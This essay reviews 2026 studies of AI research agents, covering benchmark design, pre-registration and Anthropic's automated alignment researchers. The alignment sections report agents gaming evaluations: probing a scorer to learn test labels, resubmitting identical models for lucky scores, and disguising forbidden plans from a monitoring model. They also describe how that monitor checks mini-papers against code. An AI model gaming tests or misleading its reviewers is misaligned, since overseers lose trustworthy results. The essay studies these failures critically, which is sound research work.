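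Newer and stronger models don't necessarily explain as well as they predict. In *EurekaBench*, Geng, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave agents 26 open problems from six sciences and asked for a program that makes predictions and an explanation of the mechanism. GPT 6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 both scored 47.4% for accuracy on held-out data, just below the 48.8% for the best human work. But judges could derive only 29.4% of a list of expert-approved insights from GPT 6 Astra's mechanisms and 42.4% from Claude Fable 5.1's, compared with 69.7% from the human ones. Some of those insights came from the human scientists' own findings, which favours the humans but can't explain the 13-point difference between two agents with the same predictive score.

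### A related world and a control world

Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) designed the hidden tests in *UNSATZ* to be hard to pass with a wrong mechanism. Each of their 80 simulated worlds runs on equations that a program generates from a private random seed. An agent runs experiments within a limited budget and proposes equations, and a separate program fits the coefficients. The tests go beyond what the agent could explore, using more extreme starting conditions, interventions the agent couldn't make, and runs up to ten times as long as a standard run. For most worlds, the average error has to stay below a tenth of the system's own variation in every group of tests. GPT 6 Astra solved 48 worlds and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 38.

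One failure shows why such tests are useful. In a world with two competing populations, a DeepSeek model revised its equations, which reduced the error on its own data by 76% but raised the error on the hidden tests from 0.29 to 126. The new equations made one population grow without limit once it passed a certain size, which had never happened under the same conditions in the agent's experiments.

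But even these tests don't guarantee that the equations are right. GPT 6 Astra solved another two-population world with an error of 0.091, although its equations were wrong about which population used up which resource. Of the 230 final programs that passed, 224 contained different terms from the true equations. Many of these may produce nearly the same behaviour with different formulas, and Ji and colleagues deliberately score behaviour, not formulas. Finding out whether a particular term is real would require a test whose result changes when that term is removed.

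In a separate experiment, Ji and colleagues tested whether a mechanism an agent found in one world helps it in another. Each problem has an original world, a related world, and a control world. The original and related worlds share a mechanism, but it acts on different variables within different equations. The control world is identical to the related one except that a different mechanism replaces the shared one. After an agent has studied the original world, new copies of it study the other two. One copy starts with nothing, one with the equations the agent found in the original world, and one with that world's true equations.

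If a mechanism helps because it is correct, it should help in the related world but not in the control world. It should help in both if any set of equations would have been useful as an example of how to write an answer. The control world serves much the same purpose as random rewards did for Qwen.

| Starting point | Solved the related world | Solved the control world |
|---|---|---|
| Correct equations for the original world | 15 of 42 | 2 of 42 |
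| Incorrect equations or none | 5 of 64 | 1 of 64 |

Correct equations helped in the related world, and a difference this large would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.002). Wrong equations seem to have helped little. Agents that hadn't solved the original world solved the related one in 1 of 29 attempts when they started from their own equations, and in 7 of 30 when they started from the true ones.

These numbers are small and come from only four problems, each attempted by nine models. The top row of the table also includes six attempts by agents that had found correct equations themselves. Those agents may have been better, or their problems easier. In a fairer comparison without those six attempts, agents given the true equations solved the related world in 10 of 36 attempts, compared with 4 of 35 for agents that started with nothing. This difference is in the same direction but much less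 certain.

The result for the control world is weaker still. Agents solved it in 3 of 106 attempts, compared with 20 of 106 for the related world. Their success rate was about three times as high with correct equations as without them, but three successes are too few to tell whether the equations helped there too. Control worlds that agents solve more often would give a clearer answer.

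## Automated architecture search for molecules: predictions fixed in advance

Eulig worked out what the agents' explanations implied only after seeing their results. In *What an Autonomous Agent Discovers About Molecular Transformer Design*, Wijaya (2026) instead reports recording predictions first. The agent in this study rewrote the training code of small neural networks and ended up with different designs for drug-like molecules, proteins and English text. A possible explanation is that it found a design suited to each kind of data. One prediction based on this explanation came true and another failed badly. Wijaya made both predictions, and the agent's only job was to improve a score.

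### What the agent could change

Each network was a transformer with about 8.6 million parameters that learned to predict the next symbol in a sequence. Molecules were written as SMILES strings, which spell out atoms and bonds in ordinary characters. Proteins were written as strings of letters that stand for amino acids, and the English text came from web pages. The score was bits per byte on validation data, which measures how poorly the network predicts the data, so lower is better.

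The agent was OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.4 in a version of autoresearch, a framework by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. In each experiment, the agent made one change to the training program, trained the network for five minutes, and kept the change if the score improved or undid it otherwise. A search consisted of about 100 experiments, and all 3,106 experiments in the study cost about $250.

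Some changes affected the network's architecture, such as its number of layers, and others affected hyperparameters, which are training settings such as the learning rate. Wijaya compared four conditions to separate the effects of the two kinds of change.

| Condition | Architecture | Hyperparameters | Number of searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full agent | Agent can change it | Agent can change them | 5 for molecules, 3 for proteins, 5 for English |
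| Tuning only | Default | Agent can change them | 3 for each |
| Random search | Drawn at random | Default | 3 for each |
| Unchanged default | Default | Default | A single training run for each |

The tuning-only agent used the same language model and had the same number of experiments as the full agent, but it was instructed not to change the architecture. That makes it a matched control for architecture search.

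### Separating tuning from design

Wijaya splits the full agent's gain into two parts, using the average of the best scores from each condition's searches:

total gain = default − full agent

tuning gain = default − tuning only

architecture gain = tuning only − full agent

The gains from tuning and architecture add up to the total gain. For English, the total was 1.1528 − 1.1228, or about 0.030 bits per byte. Tuning alone gained 0.0058, which is 19% of the total, and the other 81% counts as architecture.

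| | Molecules | Proteins | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged default | 0.5961 | 3.9767 | 1.1528 |
| Random search | 0.5914 | 3.9707 | 1.1301 |
| Tuning only | 0.5806 | 3.9761 | 1.1470 |
| Full agent | 0.5858 | 3.9669 | 1.1228 |
| Tuning's share of the gain | 151% | 6% | 19% |
| Architecture's share of the gain | −51% | 94% | 81% |

For molecules, tuning alone gained 0.0155 while the full agent gained only about 0.010, so tuning's share is 151% and architecture's is −51%. The agent's designs may have been bad, or the full agent, which had to divide its 100 experiments between designs and settings, may have had too few left for tuning. Retraining the full agent's final program with the default architecture and the same tuned settings would separate these possibilities, but Wijaya doesn't report this ablation.

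The abstract gives p = 0.001 for the claim that tuning beat the full search on molecules, but that value comes from comparing tuning with the unchanged default. For the final scores of the tuning-only and full agents, the adjusted p-value is 0.246, and one of the five full searches did as well as the tuning-only ones. Tuning did reach good scores significantly faster (p = 0.015). So there is good evidence that tuning was enough for molecules, and weaker evidence that searching over architectures did harm.

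The 94% for proteins isn't reliable either, and Wijaya doesn't treat it as significant. One of the three tuning-only searches ended at 3.9901, worse than the default it started from. Without that search, tuning's share would be about 77% instead of 6%.

The English result is the most solid, but clever design may have contributed little to it. Random search, with no language model and no tuning, reached 1.1301 and achieved about three-quarters of the full agent's gain. It varied only the number of layers, width, number of attention heads, activation function and whether attention covered the whole text. Wijaya had deliberately left the default unoptimised, so much of the gain could come from giving the network a more suitable size and shape.

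Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, ran the autoresearch task on English web text with a larger network and compared agents with classical tuning algorithms, which use no language model. The best classical algorithm reached 0.9768 bits per byte on average, from a start of about 0.991. An agent that could rewrite the code reached 0.9770 with Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.9814 with a smaller model. The apparent conflict with the 81% may be mostly a difference in terminology, because the 14 settings that the classical algorithms could adjust included the number of layers, the width and the pattern of attention windows, all of which Wijaya counts as architecture.

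*Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (Li, 2026) attributes 94% of the variation in scores among agents' experiments on dashcam video to architecture. That number depends on which options the agents happened to try. The options included several ready-made image models that did far worse than the best video model, and choosing between these models counted as architecture. The 94% is a share of variation in scores, so it isn't comparable with Wijaya's 81%, which is a share of an improvement.

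In *Closed-loop Auto Research for Molecular Property Prediction* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026), an agent could change the description of the molecule, the model or the training data, but only one of these at a time. On one group of four properties, the agent improved held-out scores by 4.2% over a strong baseline, while a standard tuning program with as many trials improved them by 0.6%. However, the agent's changes included averaging several models trained with different random seeds, which helps with most noisy models and needs no insight into chemistry. A tuning program that could also average models would be a fairer control.

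Ning and colleagues scored each chosen version once on a sequestered test. One model search that had gained 4.1% on validation data gained only 0.3% on the test. Wijaya's scores all come from the validation data that the agent was optimising against, and each search had about 100 attempts while the default had only one, so the gains over the default are probably inflated. Comparing the full agent with the tuning-only agent is fairer, since both had many attempts.

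### One prediction held and another failed

If the agent was tailoring its designs to the data, separate searches on the same kind of data should end with similar designs. Wijaya described the best design from each of the 13 full searches by features such as depth, width and activation function, and measured how far apart the designs were. Two designs from different kinds of data were on average 1.43 times as far apart as two from the same kind. A ratio that high rarely occurred when Wijaya shuffled the data labels 10,000 times (p = 0.004). Among other differences, the designs for molecules tended to be shallow and wide, while those for English shared more of the attention computation between heads.

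This agrees with the tempting explanation, although the features also included optimizer settings, so some of the clustering may reflect tuning.

The other prediction was about transferring designs between kinds of data. A design tailored to molecules should lose some of its advantage on English. Wijaya predicted that only 35% of the agent's individual changes would be universal, meaning they would lose less than 1% when transferred. All 41 changes met this criterion. If the true rate were 35% and the changes were independent, the probability of this result would be 0.35⁴¹, or about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹.

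Wijaya concluded that the differences between the designs didn't come from what each kind of data needed, at least for networks this small. Wijaya's new explanation is that early results on each kind of data led the agent to try different things first, and that the changes it found would have helped on any of them. This is plausible, because two of the changes that Wijaya lists as useful everywhere, grouped-query attention and gated layers, were already well established in language models, and GPT-5.4's training data probably described them.

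But Wijaya arrived at the new explanation after seeing the results, so those results can't test it. Testing it requires a new prediction. For example, someone could give a molecule agent the first ten changes that an English agent had kept, and let it continue from there. If the order of discovery matters most, the agent should end up with something close to an English design. If a particular design does suit molecules better, the agent should move towards the molecular designs.

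### How much can a 1% threshold hide?

Wijaya measures degradation as the percentage change in bits per byte from the native design, which the agent found on that kind of data. But the agent's gains were only a few percent or less. On molecules, 1% of the score is about 0.006, more than half of the total gain of 0.010. On English it is about 0.011, more than a third of the gain. On proteins it is about 0.040, four times the total gain of 0.0098. Even the unchanged default is within 0.3% of the agent's protein designs, so it would count as a successful transfer by this standard.

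The threshold is even more lenient for individual changes, because each accounts for only part of a search's gain. A change could be useless on new data and still pass. Suppose changes tailored to one kind of data would pass 99% of the time. Then 41 passes out of 41 would have a probability of 0.66 if the changes were tailored and close to 1 if they were universal, so this result favours universality by only about 1.5 to 1. The tiny p-value doesn't strengthen this evidence, because it only rules out a pass rate of 35%.

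It would be better to measure the loss as a share of the gain:

share lost = (score with the transferred design − score with the native design) / (score with the default − score with the native design)

A value of 0 means the transferred design keeps the whole gain, and 1 means it does no better than the default. Wijaya gives percentage changes for whole designs, which can be roughly converted to this scale using the average gains above.

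| Design found on | Tested on | Change in score | As a share of the gain there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecules | Proteins | 0.08% better | 32% better |
| Molecules | English | 0.02% better | 1% better |
| Proteins | Molecules | 0.71% better | 41% better |
| Proteins | English | 0.80% worse | 30% worse |
| English | Molecules | 0.05% worse | 3% worse |
| English | Proteins | 0.15% better | 61% better |

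By this measure, the prediction still fails for whole designs. Only the protein design on English lost a substantial part of the gain, and the 1% threshold would not have detected that 30% loss. The two rows that swap molecules and English are the most informative, because those data differ most and both designs kept nearly all of the gain. The results on proteins provide little evidence, because the three tuning-only searches there differed from one another by more than twice the total gain. The conversion also can't correct the count of 41, which would require each change's loss as a share of its own contribution.

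Five minutes is also a short time to train a network. Wijaya trained 20 random designs on molecules for both five minutes and two hours, and the rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.54. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, about three in ten pairs of designs would change order with longer training. Designs that seem equally good after five minutes might also differ after two hours. Wijaya accepts that the short runs can identify only large improvements, but most of the differences are below 1%.

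### Recording a prediction first

Wijaya's transfer test can serve as a worked example of pre-registration. A stricter version would go like this:

1. Derive the prediction from the mechanism. If the agent tailored its designs, a molecular design should lose much of its advantage on English, and an English design should lose much of its advantage on molecules. The reasoning belongs in the registration, because otherwise nobody can tell whether a failure counts against the mechanism. Tailoring implies some loss, for instance, but by itself it doesn't imply that 35% of changes will be universal instead of 20% or 60%.
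2. State what the rival explanations predict. If the agent found generally useful changes in a different order each time, transferred designs should keep nearly all of their advantage. Clustering is a poor test here because both explanations allow for it.
3. Fix the threshold and the analysis. The researcher might count a loss of at least half the gain as support for tailoring, a loss of less than a tenth as evidence against it, and anything in between as undecided. The plan should also give the number of repeats, the length of training and the treatment of crashed runs.
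4. Record the plan before running the test, on a public registry that dates it and prevents later edits. OSF Registries and AsPredicted are two that researchers commonly use.
5. Report every registered prediction, including those that failed, and explain any departure from the plan.

Wijaya did well on the last step. Besides the failed 35% prediction, the paper reports that two other predictions about transfer failed and that another held only in part. The fourth step is harder to check, because Wijaya calls the hypotheses pre-registered but gives no registry link or timestamp. Readers have to trust that the predictions came first. The failed 35% prediction makes this easier to believe, since someone inventing predictions afterwards would be unlikely to choose one that was so wrong.

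The main purpose of fixing predictions in advance is to stop people from presenting explanations they fitted to the results as predictions, a practice psychologists call HARKing ("hypothesizing after results are known"). Someone who had seen only the clustering could have written a convincing paper about designs adapted to chemistry, while someone who had seen the transfer results first could have written an equally convincing one about universal principles and claimed to have expected them.

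Psychology adopted pre-registration after a crisis of this kind. In a large replication project in 2015, 97% of the original studies had significant results, but only 36% of the replications did. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) reports that pre-registered studies tend to find smaller effects and more null results. We would expect this if registration reduces selective reporting, though researchers who choose to register may also be more careful in other ways.

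### Safe predictions and private pilots

Registering a prediction in advance doesn't make it worth testing. Wijaya also predicted that the agent would rediscover techniques already known from modelling molecules. It rediscovered four of five, and Wijaya counts the prediction as supported. But a technique counted as rediscovered if a search of about 100 experiments kept even one change that used it, and three of the five techniques also appeared in all five English searches. An agent with no specific knowledge of molecules could have passed this test, so the result is little evidence of tailoring to molecules.

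Vague predictions have a similar problem. "The design will transfer less well" could be true of a loss of 0.05% or 50%, and a researcher can decide afterwards which one counts. If an agent fixes only a description of its method in advance, and no prediction, readers have even less to check.

The other gap is the private pilot, in which a researcher runs the experiment, sees the result and then registers the "prediction". Cheating this way was slow and expensive when experiments took months and needed hundreds of volunteers. Training all six design swaps in the table above would take 30 minutes and cost about 22 cents at the GPU price Wijaya paid. A research agent might do the same without intending to deceive, because it tries things out before it writes a plan.

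Vaccaro proposes a registration template that asks researchers to disclose how many prompts and models they tried in pilots, and whether early results shaped the hypotheses. The template is for behavioural experiments with AI agents as participants, but an agent that does research could fill in most of the same fields from its logs. Researchers could still lie, but Vaccaro argues that a dated record combined with shared raw outputs makes lying riskier.

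In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) consider studies in which a language model labels data. The researcher registers the full procedure and a list of eligible model families, then runs the deciding analysis on the first eligible model released afterwards. The researcher can't pilot the study on that model before registering because it doesn't exist yet.

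They tested this on two tasks with no real effect to find. In one, models looked for AI-written text in peer reviews from 2020, before such text was common. In the other, models judged which of two days' food diaries had fewer calories, and the later day was lower about half the time. They tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models. When a combination produced a false effect with one model, the effect disappeared with the next model in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews and 32 of 44 for the diaries. They also registered their own experiment on March 25, 2026 and waited for the next model release, Grok 4.20, with which six of the seven false effects disappeared.

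The diary result is less impressive than it looks, because many of the "hacks" may have been chance. A false effect there meant that a model picked the later day at least 53% of the time in 100 pairs, which would happen by luck in about 31% of attempts. About 24% of all valid results reached that threshold, compared with 27% of those where the previous model had reached it, so success with one model barely predicted success with the next. Rerunning the same model on 100 new pairs might have exposed the chance results just as well, although using a future model has the advantage that the researcher can't secretly try it first.

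This approach requires waiting for the next model. For someone registering on a random day in the period studied, the median wait was about 10 days. Researchers could test claims about training methods in the same way, by naming the next openly downloadable model as the test, although models they can train from would probably be released less often.

### Registering what agents plan to do

The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) lists registering the main comparison and disclosing every test attempted among the steps that current research agents most often omit. It adds that agents check that an experiment ran and that a number changed, but rarely that the comparison was fair.

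Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, propose a central, machine-readable registry where an AI scientist would have to register each hypothesis before running any simulation or automated laboratory test. Registering takes an agent less effort than a human, because it needs only one more call to a web service, so an agent would have to skip it deliberately. The registry would also preserve failed hypotheses, which journals rarely publish and which could help train later systems. Bisht and colleagues admit that it would be hard to get everyone to agree on such a registry and use it.

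The number of registered hypotheses could also be a problem. If an agent registers 1,000 false hypotheses and tests each at the usual 5% level, about 50 will give significant results, all of them properly registered. Its papers would therefore need to state how many related hypotheses it had registered.

#### Is it worth the trouble?

The economist John Horton and colleagues doubt that registration makes sense when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, writing that "it is hard to see what the benefit would be". Vaccaro replies that cheap experiments make it easier to keep searching until something works. To demonstrate this, Vaccaro ran 2,430 versions of an experiment on the anchoring effect, in which an irrelevant number sways a language model's answers. Depending on the version, the models showed a strong effect, none or the reverse.

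The objection is still partly right. If a test is easy to run, a sceptic can repeat it on new data, and a repeat by someone else is better evidence than a registration. But the sceptic has to know which test to repeat. Publishing the code, which machine-learning researchers often prefer to registration, lets others rerun the version that worked without showing them the versions that didn't.

Vaccaro's template addresses a more serious worry, that registration would get in the way of exploration. Researchers label exploratory work as exploratory, and they can use staged plans in which a rule fixed in advance determines what happens after each stage. They don't have to register the 100 changes an autoresearch agent will make, which nobody could usefully do because each change depends on the result of the last.

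This suggests letting a research agent search freely until it has a method and an explanation, then having it stop and register what the explanation and its main rivals predict for a test it hasn't run. Someone else would then run the test, or the agent would run it under supervision. In Wijaya's study, the search for a single design took over eight hours of training, so half an hour of registered transfer tests would have added about 6% to that time. Repeating those tests with two-hour training runs would take another 12 hours, which is a more realistic estimate of the time needed to find out whether the designs really differ.

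## Anthropic's automated alignment researchers: explanations frozen before the results

An agent can also commit to an explanation without registering a prediction. In 2026, the AI company Anthropic published two studies in which agents researched alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend. In the later study, each agent had to write down its method and reasons before it saw a score, and a monitoring model compared this text with the agent's code. The agents' methods did well on unusually varied tests, which raises the question of why the explanation is still needed.

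### A weak teacher and a strong student

If AI systems become more capable than people, people will have to train them with judgements less reliable than the systems' own. Burns and colleagues studied a small version of this problem in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). A weak model labels the training examples, errors included, and a strong model learns from those labels. Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered (PGR), which *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives as:

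PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak)

"Weak" is the weak model's accuracy, "weak-to-strong" is the strong model's accuracy after learning from the weak model's labels, and "strong ceiling" is the strong model's accuracy after learning from correct labels. If these accuracies were 60%, 79.4% and 80%, the PGR would be 19.4/20, or 0.97. If the strong model were only as accurate as the weak model after learning from its labels, the PGR would be 0.

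In April, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this problem to nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*). The teacher had 0.5 billion parameters and the student 4 billion, and the main task was to pick the better of two chatbot replies. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

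The 0.97 isn't quite a held-out score. The agents couldn't see the test labels, but they could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this essentially turned the test set into a validation set. Some agents worked out individual labels by changing one prediction and seeing how the score changed.

Better evidence comes from two datasets not used to develop the method, although Wen and colleagues allowed some retuning of its settings. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method scored 0.94 at judging maths solutions and 0.47 at judging code, which was still double the human baseline. Another top method scored 0.75 on maths but made performance on code worse.

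Wen and colleagues also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The score rose by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic says this was the most effective method, but the method named in the technical report had scored only 0.78, so the one that scored 0.97 may never have been tried on the production system.

One agent scored well on the maths task without using the weak teacher. It noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually correct and told the student to choose that answer. The score was real, but it didn't come from learning from a weak teacher, which was the mechanism under study. PGR depends only on accuracies, so it doesn't show which mechanism produced them. Anthropic disqualified the entry after detecting the trick.

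A harder test set might not have exposed this shortcut. Wen and colleagues found that high-scoring methods that exploited patterns in the maths and code datasets also passed their out-of-distribution tests, which use data from a different source or of a different difficulty. The most common answer is presumably often right for new maths problems too.

### Ten failures and three further tests

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports on agents running Claude Opus 4.8 that worked on ten alignment failures in models of about 2 to 7 billion parameters. The failures included deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), compliance with jailbreaks (prompts that disguise a harmful request) and prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in material the model is processing). Five agents worked on each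 failure for up to 48 hours, and each method got about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor.

For each benchmark, the score was the share of the gap to perfect performance that the method closed:

share closed = (score − untrained score) / (1 − untrained score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this share over three to five benchmarks. A geometric mean multiplies the values and takes a root, so a method scored zero overall if it left any benchmark unimproved. The winning methods closed from 26% of the gap (for sycophancy) to 96% (for reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flawed measure of its goal). Each winner was among the best of many attempts, usually 150 or more, so these scores are probably inflated. On deception, though, Anthropic reports an average of 85% over several searches, so the winner's 82% wasn't just the result of one lucky search.

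Chen and colleagues then tested the methods in three other ways. For each failure, they had held out a benchmark that measures the same misbehaviour in a new setting. For prompt injection, this was InjecAgent, in which the model operates software tools. The agents never saw these benchmarks, and the operating system stopped them from opening the data. The top method beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark for all ten failures.

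The multi-turn audits used Petri, an open-source tool in which a language model invents a scenario, talks to the model under test for one, three or five turns and tries to provoke the misbehaviour. A judge then rates the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst. In three-turn audits, the agents' methods lowered the average rating from 8.7 to 2.1 for prompt injection and from 7.5 to 5.7 for deception. The methods improved on the untrained model's ratings for almost every failure and conversation length.

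Chen and colleagues also applied the methods to models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large, some from a different developer. The largest increase in size was from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters to a Phi model with 14 billion. The gains on the held-out benchmarks persisted, and the larger models also did better in the audits.

These tests make some explanations of the scores much less likely, such as that a model had only learned a benchmark's format or that a method exploited a quirk of one small model. They weren't meant to distinguish between explanations of why an effective method works. Chen and colleagues deliberately chose held-out benchmarks where the failure arises in the same way as in the benchmarks the agents optimised. This is a sensible way to test whether a fix generalises, but nearly any explanation of a real fix would predict success on the held-out benchmarks.

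Even showing where a method works can require more than one held-out benchmark. In a separate experiment, agents working on prompt injection had a score from only one benchmark. The first release of Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* gives the winning method's results on four benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Did the agents optimise it? | Share of the gap closed |
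|---|---|---|
| Open-Prompt-Injection | Yes | 70.9% |
| InjecAgent | No | 69.4% |
| Tensor Trust, hijacking | No | 2.0% |
| Tensor Trust, extraction | No | −11.9% |

The method transferred to InjecAgent but not to the two Tensor Trust benchmarks, and nobody has explained why. Someone who looked only at InjecAgent would have concluded that it generalised very well.

In a week-long search on a model with 32 billion parameters, Chen and colleagues made a measurement that does separate two explanations. A model's safety rating can improve because it handles harmful requests better or because it refuses more of everything. Only the second explanation implies that the model will also refuse more harmless requests, so they measured those refusals and rejected methods that increased them. The best method that passed every check scored 21.6 on a combined measure of ten kinds of safety, while a rejected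 method scored 48.0. Of the 73 methods they rejected in that search, 69 made the model refuse too much, and several of those would have beaten the best passing method on the safety score alone.

### The mini-paper and the monitor

Before training, each agent wrote what Chen and colleagues call a mini-paper. It had to describe the method, training objective, data and settings, cite at least five earlier works, and argue why the failure arises and why the method should reduce it. It contained no results. The system froze the text before the agent saw any score and later posted it beside the result.

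A monitoring model read the mini-paper alongside the code. It rejected the method if the code differed materially from the description, or if the mini-paper left out a detail needed to reproduce the work. The evaluator scored only the exact version of the code that the monitor had approved. A check like this might have caught the AI Scientist's claim that its denoiser used all four upscaled numbers, when the code used two.

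Chen and colleagues include a mini-paper on sycophancy as an example. Its method uses pairs of replies to a user who disputes the model's answer. In one reply the model keeps its answer, and in the other it gives in. Training makes the firm reply more likely relative to the other. The agent argued that training the model only to imitate firm replies wouldn't be enough, because that never directly makes giving in less likely.

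The monitor could confirm that the code trains on such pairs with that objective, but not that making the bad reply less likely is what reduces sycophancy. Testing that would require a matched control trained only to imitate the firm replies, which the mini-paper doesn't specify. The agent expected the training to carry over to new questions, but someone who thought imitation alone reduced sycophancy would expect the same.

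#### What freezing prevents

Like pre-registration, freezing stops an agent from rewriting its explanation to suit the score. But the winning explanations could still be fitted to earlier scores, because the agents worked through long series of similar methods. Before each attempt, an agent read the leaderboard, the other agents' findings and its own notes on earlier scores. If one version of a method had done well, the agent could write a mini-paper for a slightly different version, with an explanation based on the earlier success.

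Unlike a pre-registered prediction, a frozen mini-paper also doesn't have to name a result that would count against its mechanism. It implies that the method should help, but a mini-paper that explained the same code differently would imply the same thing. The agents working on deception produced 163 methods. Chen and colleagues took the leading ones that preserved the model's general abilities and picked the one that did best on the held-out benchmark, regardless of the explanation in its mini-paper.

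#### What the monitor can compare

Comparing the agent's description with its code guards against the agent describing a method it didn't build, but the code doesn't contain the agent's reasons. After the searches, Chen and colleagues used language models to read the agents' full records, including their reasoning, and found cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases. In 26 of them, the agent had resubmitted the same model, hoping to get a higher score by chance. In eight, the agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer.

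One agent noticed that its training data would imitate a sycophancy benchmark, which the rules prohibited, and planned to "defend it as a generic pressure pattern". A mini-paper with that defense could describe the code accurately and still give a false reason for it. The plan appeared in the agent's reasoning, but comparing the mini-paper with the code might not have exposed it. None of the attempts to mislead the reviewer reached the top three on a leaderboard.

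### Did anyone take the winners apart?

Chen and colleagues print the deception winner's full mini-paper, which describes its claimed mechanism clearly enough to test. The small model the agent was trying to fix can say that the capital of Australia is Canberra, but it may agree with a passage that says Sydney. The agent trained the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gives to a neutral question. It also added pairs of matched passages, one with a true statement and one with a false one, and trained the model to affirm the first and correct the second.

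The agent called this "truth-conditional routing" and described it as the central mechanism. It argued that the model has to respond to truth, and can't just learn to contradict whatever it reads, because the matched passages differ only in whether the statement is true.

A simpler explanation is that the matched passages add little and most of the gain comes from training the model to repeat its neutral answers. The best human proposal for deception also used this training, but without the matched passages. It scored lower, but this doesn't show that the passages helped, because its author had no chance to revise it, while the agents learned from each attempt.

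The agent's reasoning also doesn't rule out memorisation. The false statements come from fixed lists of only 50 facts, so the model could simply learn which ones to correct. In that case the passages would do little for facts outside the lists. Replacing the passages with an equal amount of the other training data would show how much they contribute.

Chen and colleagues report no such ablation, for this method or any of the other nine winners. Their audits give a reason to doubt that the winner's distinctive components matter much outside the benchmarks. A method from the middle of the deception leaderboard got an average audit rating of 5.42, compared with 5.65 for the winner, a difference well within the margin of error. Any benefit the matched passages gave the winner on the leaderboard didn't show up in the audits. Models this small may be unable to get much more honest, which is one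 of three possibilities Chen and colleagues raise but haven't tested.

#### A search with ingredients removed

The closest thing to an ablation concerns sycophancy. Chen and colleagues repeated the whole search three times, each time forbidding certain ingredients.

| What the agents could use | Share of the gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on public data | 6.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, with freedom to construct data | 4.5% |
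| The same freedom, plus self-distillation | 18.7% |
| Anything within the study's rules | 26.4% |

Self-distillation here means training a model to match the outputs of a frozen copy of itself. The winning method in the unrestricted search combined it with activation steering, which shifted the copy's internal signals away from a direction associated with sycophancy so that the copy produced better training outputs. Chen and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement comes from self-distillation and most of the rest from steering.

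This is an ablation of the search, though, not of the winning method. The best method in each row came from a different search and may also differ from the others in its data and settings. Each row comes from only one search, scored only on the benchmarks the agents were optimising.

Other experiments on the same problem suggest how large the noise could be. When Chen and colleagues took away resources such as web search and the agents' shared forum, the best scores ranged from 17.1% to 29.4%. They say that results varied more between repeated searches under the same conditions than between conditions. The 7.7-point difference between the last two rows of the table could therefore easily be chance. The 14.2-point difference that came with self-distillation is harder to dismiss as chance, but it needs repeating too.

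Testing the role of steering in the winning method would take only ten hours on one graphics processor, with ten 30-minute training runs with steering and ten without it.

The April study leaves a similar gap. Wen and colleagues write that their agents usually ran extensive ablations while developing a method and so had already removed most useless parts, but they don't publish the ablation results. The five methods they describe step by step scored between 0.62 and 0.93 and don't include the one that reached 0.97.

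### Are good outcomes enough?

Suppose a training method makes a model more honest, both on a benchmark the developer never saw and in conversations that another model invented, and the method also works on a model four times as large. It isn't obvious why anyone should also ask why it works. Users want an honest model, and these tests are far more direct evidence of honesty than a theory of the training is. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane discovered how it works, and it still helped patients. An explanation can even do harm if people trust it enough to skip a test that would have exposed a problem.

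Requiring explanations would also give up much of what agents are good at. The August agents proposed 1,601 methods, too many for experts to establish why each one works. Each agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher. Preferring satisfying explanations might lead researchers to worse methods. Wen and colleagues say that estimating the probability that each label is correct may sound elegant but do worse than simple self-distillation. Researchers who worry that a method will fail on a new task can test it on that task.

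The approach has also had some success with a much stronger model. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, Sonnet had closed 65% of the gap to a perfect audit score, compared with 72% for the released model. This isn't a held-out result, because the agent was optimising the audit score. A company deciding what to try next would still take it seriously, even without a theory of why the data worked.

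This case is strong when someone can test a method wherever they plan to use it. The main reply is that users can learn from an explanation where a method will stop working before they use it there. For example, Wen and colleagues say the April method that worked on maths made results worse on code because it relied heavily on the student's own predictions before training, which were much weaker on code. If they are right, an engineer can check how good those predictions are on a new task and avoid the method where they are poor. The engineer could not have learned to check this from the good scores on chat and maths.

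The trial on Claude Sonnet 4 went wrong in a similar way. The method it tested uses the strong model's own preference between two replies to correct the weak model's labels. Wen and colleagues found that these preferences were too weak on the production data to correct much. Someone who knew the method depended on them could have measured their strength first and perhaps avoided the trial.

Ordinary tests found both failures, and the explanations came afterwards, which is a fair point in favor of relying on outcomes. Wen and colleagues don't report predicting either failure, and they haven't confirmed their explanations. For Sonnet 4, they suspect that they measured the preferences too crudely by asking the model for a single letter, A or B. If a better measurement produced strong preferences and the method still failed, that would count against the explanation. A wrong explanation can also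 mislead researchers about where a method works, so the case for explanations only supports relying on those that have survived a test, such as a regime-shift check on the next task.

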